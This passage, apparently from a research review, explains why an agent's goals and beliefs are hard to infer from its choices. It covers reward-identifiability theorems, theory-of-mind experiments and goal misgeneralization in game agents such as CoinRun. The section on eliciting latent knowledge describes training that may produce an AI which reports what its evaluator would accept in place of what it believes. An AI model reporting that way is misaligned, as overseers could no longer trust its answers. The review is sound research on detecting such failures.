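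Some parts of a reward can't be inferred, no matter how many environments we observe the agent in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for cases where something in the environment, such as the weather, changes independently of what the agent does. The robot may enjoy sunshine, but no button brings sunshine, so the enjoyment adds the same amount to every option and the robot's choices don't reveal it. For the same reason, Mr Smith's bets didn't reveal how much he cared about his wife's life.

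All these results require the observer to know what the agent believes in both environments. The agent in the proofs chooses the best policy for the transition probabilities in the formulas, so those must be the probabilities it believes. Suppose the robot wants the storeroom and nobody has told it about the swap. It will prefer green by 2 under both wirings. An observer who assumes the robot knows the wiring will calculate that c is 2 and d is 0, and conclude that the robot dislikes the red button and doesn't care about the storeroom. Under that assumption, the theorem implies that no other reward function fits, apart from adding a constant. If the robot has heard a rumour of the swap and thinks there is an even chance it happened, its preference for green drops from 2 to 0. The observer will then calculate that c is 1 and d is 2, and mistake the robot's doubt about the wiring for a weaker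 desire for the storeroom and a mild dislike of the red button.

Adding environments does not help an observer who has to infer the agent's beliefs separately in each one. With two states and two actions, each new environment gives the observer two more numbers from the policy but adds four more transition probabilities to infer. The observer has to assume that the agent's beliefs in different environments are connected, for example by a learning rule, and methods that estimate beliefs and rewards together make such assumptions.

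### Assuming the goal instead

An observer who knows the goal can use the same equations to find the belief. If the robot gains 4 from each step in the storeroom and cares about nothing else, its preference for green is 0.5 × m × 4, or 2m. If it still prefers green by 2 after the swap, m is 1, so it believes the old wiring is still in place. The observer can infer only m from the policy, and needs a further assumption to find the two probabilities whose difference is m.

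Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, applied this approach to professional tennis players, who can serve to the receiver's left, right or body. The goal is unusually clear, and Rawat and Rust explain that it is reasonable to give the server a reward of 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. The server has to judge how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely it then is to win the point. These probabilities may depend on the score and on the directions of the last two first serves, which makes 324 situations. Estimating the probabilities separately for each situation would have required 4,536 numbers for each pair of players, so the researchers used formulas that required 44.

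They first estimated the true probabilities from match records and calculated the best way to serve. All the elite players they analysed would have won significantly more games with the best strategy. Rafael Nadal, serving to Novak Djokovic, would have won 91.5% of his service games instead of 71%, if Djokovic did not adapt. The gains are this large because small advantages on each point add up. A server who wins 50% of points wins half the service games, and one who wins 55% of points wins 62.3% of them.

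Anderson and colleagues then estimated which beliefs would make the players' actual choices reasonable. They assumed in turn that the server looks ahead to the end of the serve, the point or the game. Looking ahead to the end of the point usually fitted best. Given the beliefs estimated under that assumption, planning for the whole game would have gained the server almost nothing. They conclude that the players serve badly mainly because they misjudge their own and their opponents' strengths, and that inability to optimise plays little part.

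This conclusion depends on the assumed goal. If servers also care about staying unpredictable for the rest of the match, some of what looks like false belief is due to their goal. The researchers partly answer this objection by calculating strategies that mix the directions, are harder for a receiver to detect, and would also have won significantly more games.

### A known goal and an untested belief

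An observer may know an AI system's goal and have a full record of its behaviour in training, and still be unable to predict what it will do after a distribution shift. Bellot and colleagues prove this for grounded agents. Grounding assumes rational expectations only for the training environment, so the agent's beliefs about the effects of every decision are correct there.

In their medical example, another drug holds the new patients' blood pressure at a fixed level. Imagine five equally common types of patient, where the type stands for hidden factors such as fitness. The AI cannot observe the type. Two world models, X and Y, describe the patients as follows:

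| Patient type | Already has that blood pressure in training? | What works in training | What works with blood pressure fixed, on Model X | What works with blood pressure fixed, on Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | first treatment | first treatment | first treatment |
| 2 | no | first treatment | neither | second treatment |
| 3 | no | second treatment | first treatment | second treatment |
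| 4 | yes | both | both | both |
| 5 | no | neither | first treatment | second treatment |

In training, the models make the same predictions about every patient. The first treatment works for 60% of patients and the second for 40%. Once the drug fixes everyone's blood pressure, the expected utilities of the first and second treatments are 0.8 and 0.2 under Model X, but 0.4 and 0.8 under Model Y. If Model X is true and the AI has learned Model Y, it will prescribe the second treatment, which works for one patient in five, instead of the first, which works for four in five. The AI will make this mistake even though its goal is right and nothing in training contradicted its beliefs.

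Training rules out some possibilities. Types 1 and 4 already had the relevant blood pressure, so every grounded model agrees about them, and only types 2, 3 and 5 are open. The first treatment therefore works for between 40% and 100% of the new patients. The second works for type 4 and fails for type 1, so it works for between 20% and 80%. According to the AI's model, the advantage of the first treatment over the second may be anything from 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. This range is narrower than the −1 to 1 possible without any observations, but it still includes both positive and negative values, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

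An observer can sometimes predict the AI's choice. Suppose 90% of the training patients had that blood pressure, and that 80% of all patients both had it and recovered on the first treatment, compared with 20% for the second. The first treatment would then work for at least 80% of the new patients and the second for at most 20% + 10% = 30%, so a grounded AI would certainly choose the first. In general, the bounds are tighter when the new conditions were common in training, or when the AI is grounded in several environments. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns that something about the patients will change but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, whatever the AI did in training.

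The bounds also widen when the goal is uncertain. Suppose the AI pursues its own notion of health. The observer knows only that whenever the doctors' test indicates that a patient is healthy, the patient is also healthy by the AI's notion with a probability of at least 0.9. The advantage of the first treatment could then be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer can assume no connection between the AI's notion and the test, the range is again −1 to 1.

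### A correct world model and an untested goal

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers the reverse case, in which the agent may have a perfect model of its environment but training does not determine its goal. The paper treats an agent as a rule that gives a policy for each distribution, or set of conditions the environment might be in. An agent is robustly capable on some distributions if its policy for each of them is optimal for a given utility function.

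A training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between two utility functions if the same policies are best for both in every training distribution. An alternative utility function diverges substantially from the intended one if, in some distribution, every policy that is best for the alternative does very badly by the intended one. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent is robustly capable by the intended utility function in training, but in new conditions is robustly capable by some other utility function and does very badly by the intended one.

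Lemma 1 of the paper concerns a training method that may produce any agent robustly capable in training. If the training environment is ambiguous between the intended utility function and one that diverges substantially from it, the method may produce an agent that goal-misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent that has a correct world model and pursues the alternative goal everywhere. In training, its policies are also the best ones for the intended goal, so the method may produce it. In some other distribution, the agent does very badly at the intended goal.

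The button robot fits this pattern if its operators want it in the storeroom and train it only on the old wiring. Always pressing green is the best policy for both being in the storeroom and avoiding the red button, so training may produce a robot with either goal. When the wires change, a robot that knows about the change but avoids the red button will go to the yard and stay there. Training on both wirings would have removed this ambiguity. The lemma gives no probability for the bad outcome, and a training method that favours some capable agents over others may avoid it.

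The paper observes that when Bellot and colleagues allow for a mistaken goal, they consider only goals that remain correlated with the intended one. Avoiding the red button is not such a goal, because it keeps the robot in the storeroom under the old wiring but out of it under the new wiring.

The definition of goal misgeneralization refers only to policies, so it also counts some failures caused by false beliefs. A robot that wants the storeroom but has not heard about the wires also presses green after the swap. Its policy is the best one for avoiding the red button and does very badly by the intended goal. The robot therefore meets the definition, although its goal is right and only its belief is false.

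Testing the agent in more conditions can narrow this gap. The paper relies on a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which says that an agent that comes close to the best policy across all shifts must have a nearly correct model of its environment. Among other conditions, the theorem requires that the best policy change when the environment does. The goal of avoiding a button does not meet this condition, so a robot that always presses green could have any beliefs about the wires. But if the operators rewire the panel repeatedly, and the robot changes buttons each time and reaches the storeroom, it would be hard to explain its success without attributing to it both true beliefs about the wires and a desire to be in the storeroom.

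### Asking the agent what it believes

If the robot can answer questions, its operators could ask where the green button leads. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* examines whether training can make such answers reliable. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives the value the agent thinks most likely. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman and rules a player offside is honest but not truthful. The same is true of a referee who wrongly believes the linesmen have taken bribes and overrules their correct call.

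If developers could always check the truth, rewarding true answers would encourage honesty, because the agent would earn the most reward by giving its best guess. But developers often ask about things they cannot observe, and can only reward the answers they believe. Training may therefore produce what the paper calls an evaluation simulator, an agent that gives whatever answer its evaluator would consider correct. Under the conditions of the theorem, if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.

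The main theorem is that training may produce an evaluation simulator even if the evaluators make no mistakes in training, provided that they would make mistakes in some other conditions and the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents. This follows from Lemma 1. As long as the evaluator is always right, telling the truth and agreeing with the evaluator earn the same reward, so the training environment is ambiguous between the two goals. In the paper's example, an AI is trained on an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the AI may learn to predict what the engineer would think. The two goals lead to different answers only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

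Suppose the button robot says, after the swap, that green leads to the storeroom. It may be honest and believe the old wiring is still in place. Or it may know about the swap and be giving the answer expected by its evaluator, who has not heard about it. The robot's answer, like its other behaviour, fits either a false belief or a wrong goal. The theorem applies to training methods that depend only on what the agent does, so it leaves open whether developers could train an honest agent by examining its internal workings.

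## Experiments on choosers whose beliefs and goals are known

An experimenter who already knows what an agent believes and wants can check whether an observer has inferred it correctly. The experimenter can program beliefs and goals into a simulated agent, or at least tell a human agent what to aim for. Psychologists and computer scientists have run such experiments with both people and programs as observers.

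### People watching a hungry student

*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) starts with a student, Harold, who walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have wrongly believed it was open, or he may have known it was closed and come to return a book through the night drop box, in which case he made no mistake.

To find out how people choose between such explanations, the researchers showed sixteen viewers animations of a student looking for lunch on a campus. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots for them. From his office the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. In one animation he walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats at the Korean truck. The viewers rated how much he liked each truck and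 what he had expected to find in the far spot. Although the Mexican truck never appears, most concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find that truck there.

The researchers compared these ratings with the output of a Bayesian model. It considers many combinations of beliefs and desires and weighs each one by

P(belief, desire | walk) ∝ P(walk | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire).

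The last factor is the prior, which gives roughly equal probability to every combination on a grid. In the 2011 version, each truck is worth between −20 and 100 to the student, and each step subtracts 1 from his total. The factor before the prior comes from a planner, in which the student notices whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs, and usually takes the step with the highest expected value.

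A small example shows what the walk reveals. Suppose the Korean truck is 5 steps from the office, and the corner with a view of the far spot is 10 steps away. From the corner, the far spot is 5 steps further on and the Korean truck is 15 steps back. Write p for the student's initial probability that the Mexican truck is in the far spot, and M and K for the values of Mexican and Korean food. If he has no interest in Lebanese food, going straight to the Korean truck is worth K − 5, and checking the far spot first is worth p(M − 15) + (1 − p)(K − 25). He should therefore check if

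p × (M − K + 10) > 20.

If Mexican food is worth 40 more to him than Korean, he needs a probability above 0.4 to make the trip worthwhile, and if it is worth 90 more, a probability above 0.2 is enough. The trip alone therefore doesn't show whether he thought he was likely to find Mexican food or just wanted it very much. Turning back at the corner is easier to interpret, because by then he has seen both trucks. The Lebanese truck is 10 steps closer, so if he goes back to the Korean truck, he must value Korean food at least 10 more than Lebanese.

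Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, compared the model with three simpler ones across 73 animations. They apparently reanalyzed the data from the 2011 study, since the design and the number and sex of the viewers match. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's output rose and fell exactly in line with the viewers' average ratings.

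| Model | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Assumes the student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Assumes walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Uses only the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The model that assumes true beliefs also does badly on desires, because a student who knew where the trucks were would have no reason to walk around the building and come back. The full model fits desires better than beliefs. Baker and colleagues suggested in 2011 that beliefs are harder to infer because actions often directly show what someone wants. For example, a thirsty person reaching for a glass shows that she wants a drink more directly than she shows what she thinks is in the glass.

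The 0.78 is also weaker evidence than it seems that people reason about beliefs as the full model does, because a formula based on movement did equally well. Baker and colleagues reply that the formula's predictions fell into two clusters, with little variation within either, and that its weights had to be fitted to the viewers' answers.

The correlations show only that the viewers agreed with the model. None of these figures measures whether the viewers were right, because the animated student follows a script and wants nothing. The comparison also left out five animations in which no combination of beliefs and desires made sense of the student's route. In the 2011 analysis, those routes had produced most of the model's largest errors. People may interpret bad planners differently from good ones.

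In a second experiment, the researchers told 176 people what the walker wanted and asked them to work out the state of the world. He prefers Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and the Afghan and Burmese carts may be closed. In one puzzle, he looks at the north spot, walks to the west spot, then returns north and eats. If the west spot had held the Colombian cart, he would have gone on to look for the Afghan cart in the east. So the Afghan cart must be in the west and closed, and he has gone back for Burmese food. People overwhelmingly gave this answer, and across nineteen puzzles their judgements correlated with the model's at 0.91.

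### Temptation and closed restaurants

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, gave a program a similar task but allowed for agents that give in to temptation as well as agents with false beliefs. Their agents discount a reward that is d steps away by dividing it by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, a vegetarian café is worth 10 to Alice and a doughnut shop on the way is worth 6. When the shop is 3 steps away and the café 5, the shop is worth 1.5 and the café 1.67, so she sets out for the café. Two steps later the shop is worth 3 and the café 2.5, so she stops for doughnuts. Economists call agents like Alice naive because they wrongly expect their preferences to stay the same. Beth has the same tastes but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

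The program starts with a uniform prior over a fixed range for each of an agent's tastes, its beliefs about which places are open, its impatience, its foresight and how erratically it acts, then infers them all together. Beth's longer route passes a noodle shop. If the shop is closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. On this account, the program rates her route most plausible if she both strongly believed the shop was open and greatly valued noodles. If she knew it was closed, her route is not evidence about her taste for noodles.

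Evans and colleagues compared the program's explanations with people's. They told 120 people that the agent knew the facts and showed them two earlier trips to the café. This group rated temptation as the best explanation, whether the agent had yielded to it or avoided it. Two other groups, of 31 and 40 people, did not get this background and wrote their own explanations. The program and the people agreed on the three leading explanations in each case, and explanations that cited a false belief or a simple preference ranked above temptation. People interpreted much the same walk differently depending on what the experimenters had told them about the agent's knowledge.

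In a third experiment, an agent went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by the longer route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of fifty people said the same. This agreement is weak support for the program because the difference between 54% and an even split is within the margin of error the researchers report. The two figures also measure different things, since fifty people who were each 59% confident should all have chosen the café. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a better standard than human judgement for testing such programs.

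### Players who are wrong about the controls

When the experimenter sets the goal, attributions can be checked against a standard that does not depend on human judgement. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, used known goals to infer what people believe about the effects of their actions.

Suppose a player in a corridor wants to reach the right-hand end but thinks the left key moves her right. She keeps pressing left and ends up against the left-hand wall. An observer who assumes she knows the controls will conclude that she wanted to be there. An observer who knows her goal can infer that she is mistaken about the controls, but one task is not enough to identify the mistake, because she might believe that the left key leads to the target wherever it is. If she also presses right when the target is on the left, she has probably confused the two keys. If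 she then presses left when the observer does not know where the target is, the observer can infer that it is on the right.

Reddy and colleagues' algorithm first searches for beliefs about the controls that would make the player's actions nearly optimal on all the known tasks. It then holds those beliefs fixed and infers her goals on new tasks. This assumes that her beliefs stay the same and that she plans well with them.

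Reddy and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated players in a grid of 49 squares, any of which could be the target. They scrambled each player's beliefs about the four direction keys. The algorithm recovered these beliefs more accurately when it had data from more tasks, and when the player had confused the keys in the same way everywhere on the grid. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to learn the players' goals when it assumed that they knew the real controls, but succeeded when it used the beliefs the algorithm had recovered. A method that estimated goals and beliefs together did better than chance, but much worse than the two-stage algorithm. Reddy and colleagues say that their algorithm could in principle work without known goals, but that the correct beliefs are then usually too hard to learn.

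They also recruited twelve people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity. According to the algorithm, their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. The researchers then added an assistant that inferred where a player expected each key press to take the craft and fired the thruster that would take it there. The players landed successfully much more often. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

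The players may not have had a false belief about the game's speed. Nobody knew what they believed, and someone who understands the physics but reacts too slowly would also play as though the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may similarly know how a system works but plan with a simplified version because the full calculation is too hard. The assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would help a slow player whatever the player believed. The assistant's success is good evidence that the algorithm found a useful description of the players' mistakes, but weaker evidence that false beliefs caused those mistakes.

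### Learning the planner from examples

A program might learn how an agent plans instead of assuming that the agent makes a particular kind of mistake. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) illustrate why this is attractive with a graduate student who allows a month for a paper she expects to take two weeks, but still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A program that attributes her behaviour to impatience might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

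Their program observed simulated agents in mazes of 14 by 14 squares, with a reward or penalty on seven of the squares. Some agents planned well, while others were short-sighted or prone to temptation. Overconfident agents overestimated the chance that a move would have its most likely result, and took dangerous shortcuts. Underconfident agents underestimated that chance and took long detours. Each kind also had an erratic version that followed the Boltzmann rule.

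Because of the planner-reward theorem, the program needed some further assumption. In one version it saw 7,000 examples with known rewards, learned the planner from them and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In another version, it started with a planner trained on simulated optimal agents and adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The researchers scored each inferred reward function by how much true reward an agent could earn by pursuing it, as a percentage of the maximum:

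| Method | Average over all agents | Overconfident agent | Erratic overconfident agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes optimal planning | 67.0 | 87.5 | 7.0 |
| Assumes the Boltzmann rule | 79.7 | 70.7 | 84.1 |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5 | 82.1 | 79.2 |
| Learns both, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Learns both, with no such start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Assuming that the overconfident agent had true beliefs did no harm. The method that assumed optimal planning scored about as well with this agent as with an optimal one, for which it scored 87.3. An overconfident agent takes a risky route but still heads for the best square, and an observer who has found that square can earn nearly all the reward. Reddy and colleagues' players went to the wrong place because of their false beliefs, so the same assumption ruined the inference. The harm from wrongly assuming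 true beliefs thus depends on whether the false belief changes where the agent ends up or only how it gets there.

The last row of the table shows the planner-reward theorem in practice. Without the optimal start, the program was better at predicting what the agents would do. For the overconfident agent, it predicted 72.8% of moves in mazes with new walls, compared with 63.7% for the version with the optimal start. Yet the rewards it inferred were almost worthless, scoring 2.6 for every kind of agent, so an engineer who judged the two versions by their predictions would have chosen the wrong one. The program had probably learned to predict moves without using the reward, like Armstrong and Mindermann's fixed planner.

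Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network that learned it could only plan approximately. Replacing the network with an exact planning algorithm raised the score for an optimal agent from about 86 to 98, and this difference outweighed most of what the program had gained by learning about biases.

### How wrong the assumed planner can be

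These experiments raised the question of how far an observer's assumptions can differ from the truth before the inferred goal becomes useless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem in general terms. An agent with the true reward function R* behaves according to a planner g. The observer assumes a different planner f, and looks for a reward function R_H that satisfies

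f(R_H) = g(R*).

For the player in the corridor, g plans with the keys reversed and f plans with the real controls. The inference succeeds if R_H and R* are close enough for the observer's purpose, for example if they rank all policies in the same order. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, an observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule will correctly identify the best policies only if the agent takes its best action more often than any other. An agent that slips now and then meets this condition, but a player who has confused two keys does not, because she presses the wrong one most of the time.

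Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how large the error in the inferred reward function can be. Their measure is zero only when the two reward functions rank policies in the same order. Comparing the functions' numbers is not enough, because two functions can differ very little in their numbers and still rank all policies in opposite orders. By this measure, for many common planners, the inference is not guaranteed to be sound if the observer's assumption about the dynamics or the agent's discount factor is even slightly wrong.

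The robot with two buttons shows how a tiny error can matter so much. Suppose the green button always takes the robot to the storeroom, and the robot knows this, but the observer assumes that the button fails one time in a hundred. Now add 10 to the reward for a press that works and subtract 990 from the reward for a press that fails. On the observer's assumption, the expected reward of a press stays the same, since 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 990 = 0. For the robot, which knows that the button never fails, every press is worth 10 more. Swapping the signs would make every press worth 10 less. The observer cannot tell which of these reward functions is right, although they would lead the robot to behave in opposite ways.

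This example needs a reward function that depends on whether a particular press succeeds. If the observer knows that the robot's reward depends only on which room it is in, the same error is harmless, raising the estimated value of a step in the storeroom from 4 to about 4.04. Skalse and Abate's framework allows for such prior knowledge, and their results are most worrying for an observer who has none.

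A chooser's false belief can even help an observer who knows about it to learn what the chooser wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a chooser near a dangerous hole, with two possible rewards. A rational chooser keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards. An over-optimistic one takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. Uncertainty can help too. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that it is easier to learn how someone weighs two kinds of mistake when the decisions are more uncertain. For example, an inspector who always knows whether a part is faulty makes the same decisions however much she dislikes waste. If she is unsure and scraps every part with at least a 20% chance of being faulty, she must consider passing a faulty part four times as bad as scrapping a good one. But the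 observer can work this out only by knowing how likely she thinks a fault is.

### Labelled examples and beliefs about others

Shah and colleagues' method needs a list of every state, so it suits small mazes better than robots. Schwarzer and colleagues' supervised reward inference, from 2025, uses labelled examples to train a neural network to infer reward directly from behaviour, without a planner. It scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' mazes and also worked on simulated robot arms that reach for objects or pick them up and place them. The behaviour can even be a gesture rather than an attempt at the task, as long as the training examples contain similar gestures with known meanings.

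Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data, the method makes the best possible inference from the observed behaviour, but that inference can still be wrong about an individual. Suppose 90% of the players in the training examples had confused left and right. When a new player presses left, the network should give a 90% probability that she wants to go right. If she is one of the few who know the controls, it will probably get her goal wrong. If someone explains the controls to all the players, the network will be wrong about nearly everyone until it is trained on new examples. The network never estimates what a player believes, so an engineer cannot use it to find out whether she needs a lesson in the controls.

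Other recent work models the agent's beliefs explicitly. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) infers rewards from recordings of several interacting animals or simulated agents. An animal may approach food because it is hungry or because it expects its rival to stay away, so the method calculates the value of each action by averaging over what the animal expects the others to do. It then infers a separate reward function for each animal. In recordings of animals foraging together, it found different rewards for leaders and followers.

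The method assumes that those expectations match how the others actually behave, rather than inferring them from the animal's own choices. This is rational expectations again, applied to other agents. Suppose an animal values some food at 5 and believes there is an 80% chance that its rival will stay away, so approaching is worth 4 to it. If the rival really stays away half the time, the method will infer from the same approach that the animal values the food at 8, and so attribute its overconfidence to a stronger desire for the food. Zhang and colleagues claim only to find rewards that are compatible with the behaviour, not the animal's true reward function.

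### Known goals in a trained agent

The successful methods all used information that choices alone do not provide. The students and restaurant-goers had to fit a prior the researchers chose, Reddy and colleagues knew what their players were trying to do, and the learning programs had either examples with known rewards or a planner already close to the truth.

An engineer investigating an AI system that has failed may not have any of these. A person who agrees to land a spacecraft between two flags very probably wants to do so. The engineer knows which reward the system received in training, but that reward may not determine its goal. If the engineer assumes that it does and applies Reddy and colleagues' method to a single task, they will attribute the failure to false beliefs even if the system has the wrong goal. They will have reason to doubt the assumed goal only after testing the system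 on enough different tasks that no single set of beliefs explains its behaviour in all of them.

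## Trained game-playing agents: wrong goal or false belief?

The standard examples of trained agents that pursue the wrong goal come from video games. In a game, researchers know exactly which reward they gave in training, can move one object at a time, and can see whether the agent still plays skilfully afterwards. Langosco and colleagues built several of these examples, including the agent that ran past a coin they had moved.

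### CoinRun

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the level, and nothing else earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to choose moves from a picture of the screen, using 100,000 computer-generated levels that always had the coin at the far right beside a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The network still avoided obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

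An agent that always runs right will hit some coins by accident, so the rate of missed coins means little without a comparison. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a script that moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

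In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and made the coin invisible in some tests. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues' result was less clear. Their agent missed fewer coins than they estimated it would if the coin were invisible, so the coin may have had some influence on it.

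When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent missed far fewer coins in the test. Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough variety. Mazes needed more. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept favouring that corner until they spread the cheese over quite a large area during training.

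### Keys, chests and the critic

In another of their games, the agent collects keys and uses up one key for each chest it opens, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to collect as many keys as possible and visit chests now and then.

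The researchers also examined the CoinRun system's critic. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and so helps to train the actor. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then changed the game so that the character could walk through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. The actor reached the wall 114 times and went straight through each time. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign a high value to reaching the wall.

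When the critic predicts a reward that will not arrive, it has a false belief in a fairly literal sense. But its estimate combines the chance of a reward with the size of that reward, so a high estimate at a bare wall could mean that the critic treats the coin as probably there, or that it treats the wall itself as rewarding.

### Redescribing the failures as false beliefs

Langosco and colleagues roughly equate capabilities with understanding "the environment dynamics" and goals with "the reward function". This is the split between belief and desire, except that it leaves out beliefs about where things currently are. An agent could understand running and jumping perfectly and want the coin, but be wrong about where it is and so travel competently to the wrong place.

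Perhaps, then, the CoinRun agent wants the coin and believes it is at the right-hand end, as it was in every training level. The agent with the keys may want only to open chests and believe that there is a chest for every key. If it already has enough keys for the chests it has seen, one more key is worth

(probability that another chest remains) × (value of opening it).

An agent that is certain there is another chest and values opening it at 10 will go as far for the key as an agent that knows there are no more chests but values the key itself at 10.

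The operator could separate the two accounts of the red-box robot by showing it where the box was. Moving the coin to another spot in plain view does the same for the CoinRun agent. A player who wanted the coin and expected it at the end would change course on seeing it halfway, but the agent runs past. Armstrong and colleagues show a level in which their agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin is visible behind it. The permeable wall also counts against the false-belief account, because a player who expected a coin beside the wall would stop there to look for it.

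A false belief about the coin's location therefore explains the failure only if the agent also fails to recognise the coin, or recognises it but doesn't update its belief.

A failure to update is hard even to define for this network. It chose each move from a single picture, with no memory of earlier ones, so it could not learn during a level that the coin was somewhere unusual. The network had to store anything like a belief about where coins usually are in its weights, which only more training could change.

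A failure to recognise the coin is more plausible. Langosco and colleagues suggest that such an agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere". A network that has only seen coins beside a wall may have learned to detect the coin and wall together. Making the coin invisible does not test this idea, because it would not change the behaviour of an agent that either does not recognise the coin or does not want it.

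The same problem affects a test of intention that Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) applied to CoinRun in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. By their definition, Alice intends to make her plants grow by watering them if she would stop watering once their growth was guaranteed. The CoinRun agent does not change its behaviour even when the coin is directly in front of it, so they conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places does change its behaviour, so it passes the test.

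Ward and colleagues say that their test assumes the observer and the agent share a model of the situation. They give the example of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian, although he wanted his uncle dead. Similarly, an agent that does not recognise the coin may run past it without intending to get it, and still want coins.

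Three games from Shah and colleagues allow similar redescriptions:

| Training and test | What the agent does in the test | False belief that would explain it | Does the agent see evidence against the belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It collects apples, and shields against monsters. Training levels last 25 steps and test levels 200. | Keeps collecting shields after it has destroyed the monsters, and so gets fewer apples | More monsters may come | Only that there are no monsters now |
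| It earns rewards by chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. It learns as it goes. | Chops down all the trees and earns almost nothing for a long time | Trees grow back quickly however few are left | Not until most of the trees have gone |
| It must visit coloured spheres in the right order. A partner shows the right order in training and a wrong one in the test. | Follows the partner and collects penalties | The partner knows the right order | Yes, it observes every penalty |

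A false belief explains the tree-cutting agent's behavior at least as well as a wrong goal does. While the agent was still clumsy, it rarely cut enough trees to find out what happens when they are scarce. If capability means understanding the environment's dynamics, this is a capability failure, yet Shah and colleagues present it as a wrong goal. The shield-collecting agent's behavior is also ambiguous, because an agent that had nearly always seen monsters could reasonably prepare for more. The agent with the misleading partner had evidence that it was going wrong, so explaining its behavior by a false belief again requires assuming that it failed to update. The simpler explanation is that it had learned to follow its partner.

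The agent that chased its own keys probably had both a wrong goal and a false belief. If it only wanted to own keys, it had no reason to chase the ones it already had, so it must also have mistaken the display of those keys for keys it could still collect.

### What the maze network detects

Researchers can sometimes examine a network's internal workings to find out whether it detects an object. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), with a network that Langosco's group had trained to find cheese near the top right corner. In 5,000 mazes where the mouse controlled by the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. The researchers could predict its choice 82.4% of the time using only three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner.

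About halfway through the network, the researchers found eleven "channels", grids of numbers laid out like the maze, with high values where the cheese was. They replaced these values with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The network therefore detects the cheese and uses its location, but still sometimes goes to the corner.

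This makes a wrong goal, or a mixture of two goals, a better explanation for the maze than for CoinRun. Some doubt remains because the network was less likely to go for cheese that was further away in a straight line, even when the walking distance was the same. It may be less attracted to distant cheese, or it may detect it less clearly.

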